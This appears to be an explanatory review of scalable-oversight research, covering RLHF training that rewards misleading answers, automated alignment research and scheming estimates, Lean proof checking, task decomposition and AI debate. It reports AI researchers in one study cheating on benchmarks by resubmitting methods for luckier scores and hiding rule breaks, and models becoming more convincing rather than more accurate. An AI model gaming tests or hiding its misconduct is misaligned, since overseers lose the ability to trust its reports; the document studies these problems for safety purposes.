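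Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes, using the reward based on general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still did not gain reward while losing accuracy. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human reviewers. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how much this happens in normal training.

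*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that cutting long texts is common in popular training software and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The reviewers still caught fewer of the trained models' errors. The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training would produce such models. But the flawed set-up also resembles work that is beyond both the AI system and its reviewers. If the system can't find the right answer and the reviewers couldn't recognise it, training on their approval can do little except make the system's answers more convincing.

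### Using AI to check whether AI is safe

Some developers hope to use AI systems for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to estimate the chance that the next is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developers release the new system and use it to help test its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AI systems doing the research tries to sabotage it.

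The argument begins with tasks that have no clear test of success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment implies. Developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to test it in less dangerous situations. Someone then has to judge how much its behaviour there reveals about what it would do elsewhere.

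Another such task is combining results that share assumptions. Suppose ten studies conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on a theory that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is, the chance is at least 10%. Treating the studies as independent is the same mistake as treating reviewers as independent when they tend to miss the same errors.

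Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to catch than human researchers' errors, partly because developers train AI systems to win approval. AI researchers may also make errors that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the system being tested. Those that share training data are likely to share mistakes, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but here developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

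The volume of AI research adds to the problem. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates how long reviewers can keep up with a growing workload. If the work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers lets them keep up for only ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 more years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time before they fall behind.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

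A common reply to such worries is that people can check work they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that this is true in many fields, including alignment research. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter agreed that this is true in mathematics, computer science and physics. Another pointed out that people have compared alignment to philosophy, where concepts are vaguer and ideas are probably harder to evaluate as a result.

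Even if checking is easier than producing, it may not be easy enough. Suppose an AI system makes 100 proposals, ten of them sound, and reviewers approve 30% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones. On average, they will approve three sound proposals and 4.5 flawed ones, so only 40% of the approved proposals will be sound. If they approved only 0.5% of the flawed ones, that share would rise to 87%. Rejecting sound proposals does less harm, because an AI system can produce more. The reply that checking is easier therefore works only if reviewers hardly ever approve a flawed proposal.

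In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as machine-checked proof. He hopes that this research will help to automate the rest.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for this approach. In the study, AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. They could see their scores on several tests but not the test questions, and one further test was hidden from them. On all ten problems, the method with the highest visible score also improved the score on the hidden test.

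Human researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the AIs, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans couldn't revise theirs after seeing the results.

Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some AI researchers resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The system that checked each method's code before it ran was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some of the same things they did. Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable results and say that harder-to-supervise tasks are different, so their success doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues.

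One reader of a summary of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, objected that people would notice that AI research is unreliable and give it less weight, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. That seems likely for errors people know about, but they will find it hard to decide how much less weight to give AI research without knowing how many errors they miss.

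Another reader, who works on testing robots and other physical systems, argued that part of the problem is easier to supervise than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many the tests cover and keep looking for ones they left out. The reader conceded that this does not help with combining results that share assumptions.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, people can trust an argument without following every step. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The proof uses several advanced theories, and relatively few mathematicians could check all of it unaided. But the theorem is simply that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Once Lean has accepted the proof, reviewers can concentrate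 on whether the Lean file states that theorem correctly.

Machine checking also reduces the problem of training for approval, because good writing doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. The remaining risk is that an AI system will learn to exploit a loophole. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof. The post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and says nobody had yet done this systematically for the results OpenAI released in October.

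That release contained 722 manuscripts, which a model produced from about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the next day and also revised 14 others, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The revisions included repaired proofs and corrected statements of results. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors could be much higher, because few people had had time to read the release.

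About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. This is only weak evidence that the code prevents errors, because all three withdrawals resulted from a single mistake, and a manuscript chosen at random had about a 55% chance of having no Lean code.

Lean code is useful only if it proves what the paper says it proves. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena as saying that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its code is a less general corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

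A formal statement can also look right and mean something else. Suppose a theorem covers every whole number greater than 10 and, because of a typing error, less than 5. No such number exists, so Lean will accept almost any conclusion about it. In a real theorem, the contradiction could be hidden in several technical definitions.

People still have to check the statement, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. If each expert catches 70% of wrong statements, three independent experts will catch about 97%. An organiser can measure the real rate by giving the experts statements with small planted errors. Experts who misunderstand a definition in the same way may all miss the same mistake, so at least one should write the statement in Lean independently and compare it with the original.

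The method is becoming easier to use. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rush to translate all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage if done badly.

The more serious limitation is that Lean can check a physicist's algebra, but not whether the equations describe the real world. It also cannot check whether a safety test resembles the situations in which people will use an AI system.

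### Splitting the work into parts

Reviewers who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to judge its parts. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of catching a particular error in a 100-page analysis, but a 60% chance in a two-page section that states exactly what it has to establish. If reviewers miss errors independently of one another, catching 95% of such errors would take 29 people reading the whole document, or four reading each section.

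*FindTheFlaws* reviews evidence that checking each step can work. In one experiment on difficult competition mathematics, people labelled individual steps of AI-written solutions as right or wrong. A model trained on these labels helped solve 78% of the test problems, substantially more than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. But mathematical solutions already consist of clear steps, and it is uncertain whether the method would work as well in medicine or law.

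Developers can also train AI systems to write work that is easier to check. In a prover–verifier game, one model writes solutions and a weaker one checks them. The first model is sometimes rewarded for a correct solution and sometimes for a wrong one that gets past the checker, so the checker gets practice at catching deception. On school-level mathematics problems, this made the explanations easier to check but slightly reduced accuracy. Such training could counteract the tendency to produce errors that reviewers miss, but only if the checker also works on much harder material.

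Splitting the work has its own risks. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 82%. Someone also has to check that the parts together establish the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment is to a new system. The parts may also share assumptions, which makes it hard to combine the verdicts on them.

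Reviewers should judge each important part before they see the AI system's verdict on it, because people in Shi and colleagues' study corrected fewer mistakes when Gemini had filled in some of the parts.

### Debate between AI systems

Another approach is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If so, the opposing system will point out the error, and the judge only has to recognise it.

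Several experiments support this idea. *FindTheFlaws* summarises studies in which judges reached the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more capable. Most of these studies used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read in full. Quoting the relevant passage can settle such a question, but a quotation may not be enough when the judge lacks expertise. Most of the studies also recorded only whether the judge chose the right answer, so a judge could succeed by rejecting a false claim for a bad reason.

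Debate may also fail on harder problems. A dishonest system might produce an argument with 1,000 steps and a flaw that neither it nor its opponent can locate. The opponent may detect that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge why. An honest system can also struggle to defend a right answer that it reached by recognising complex patterns it can't explain. The judge may then prefer a wrong answer that is easier to defend.

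Judges' shared mistakes are a separate problem. If nearly all experts believe something false, a debater can build an argument on it, and adding more judges won't help. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of Bowkis's who helped develop the idea of debate, has proposed a way to reduce this risk. In his proposal, one system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute her. Human judges answer the questions the debate depends on. Irving assumes that the judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

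Bob may therefore replace the judges' answers on up to that share of questions with any answers he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers being right. To enforce the limit, the organisers save a copy of Bob before the debate and use it to decide which answers he may replace. They then test the copy on randomly chosen questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many.

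An honest argument can also lose under this rule. If Bob may replace the answers to 1% of 10,000 possible questions, he can change 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on only three of those answers, he can change all three and win even though she is right. She needs enough separate lines of argument that Bob can't undermine them all.

It is also unclear which questions to count when setting the limit. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but debaters trained to win could seek out unusual questions on which people are nearly always wrong. Comparing the judges' answters with those of larger teams that have more time and expertise could give an estimate of the judges' error rate, but it would miss any mistakes that both groups make. Another option is to let Bob replace more and more answers until the debates stop producing useful results, then reduce the limit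 slightly. That would show how much protection is possible while the debates remain useful, but not whether it is enough.
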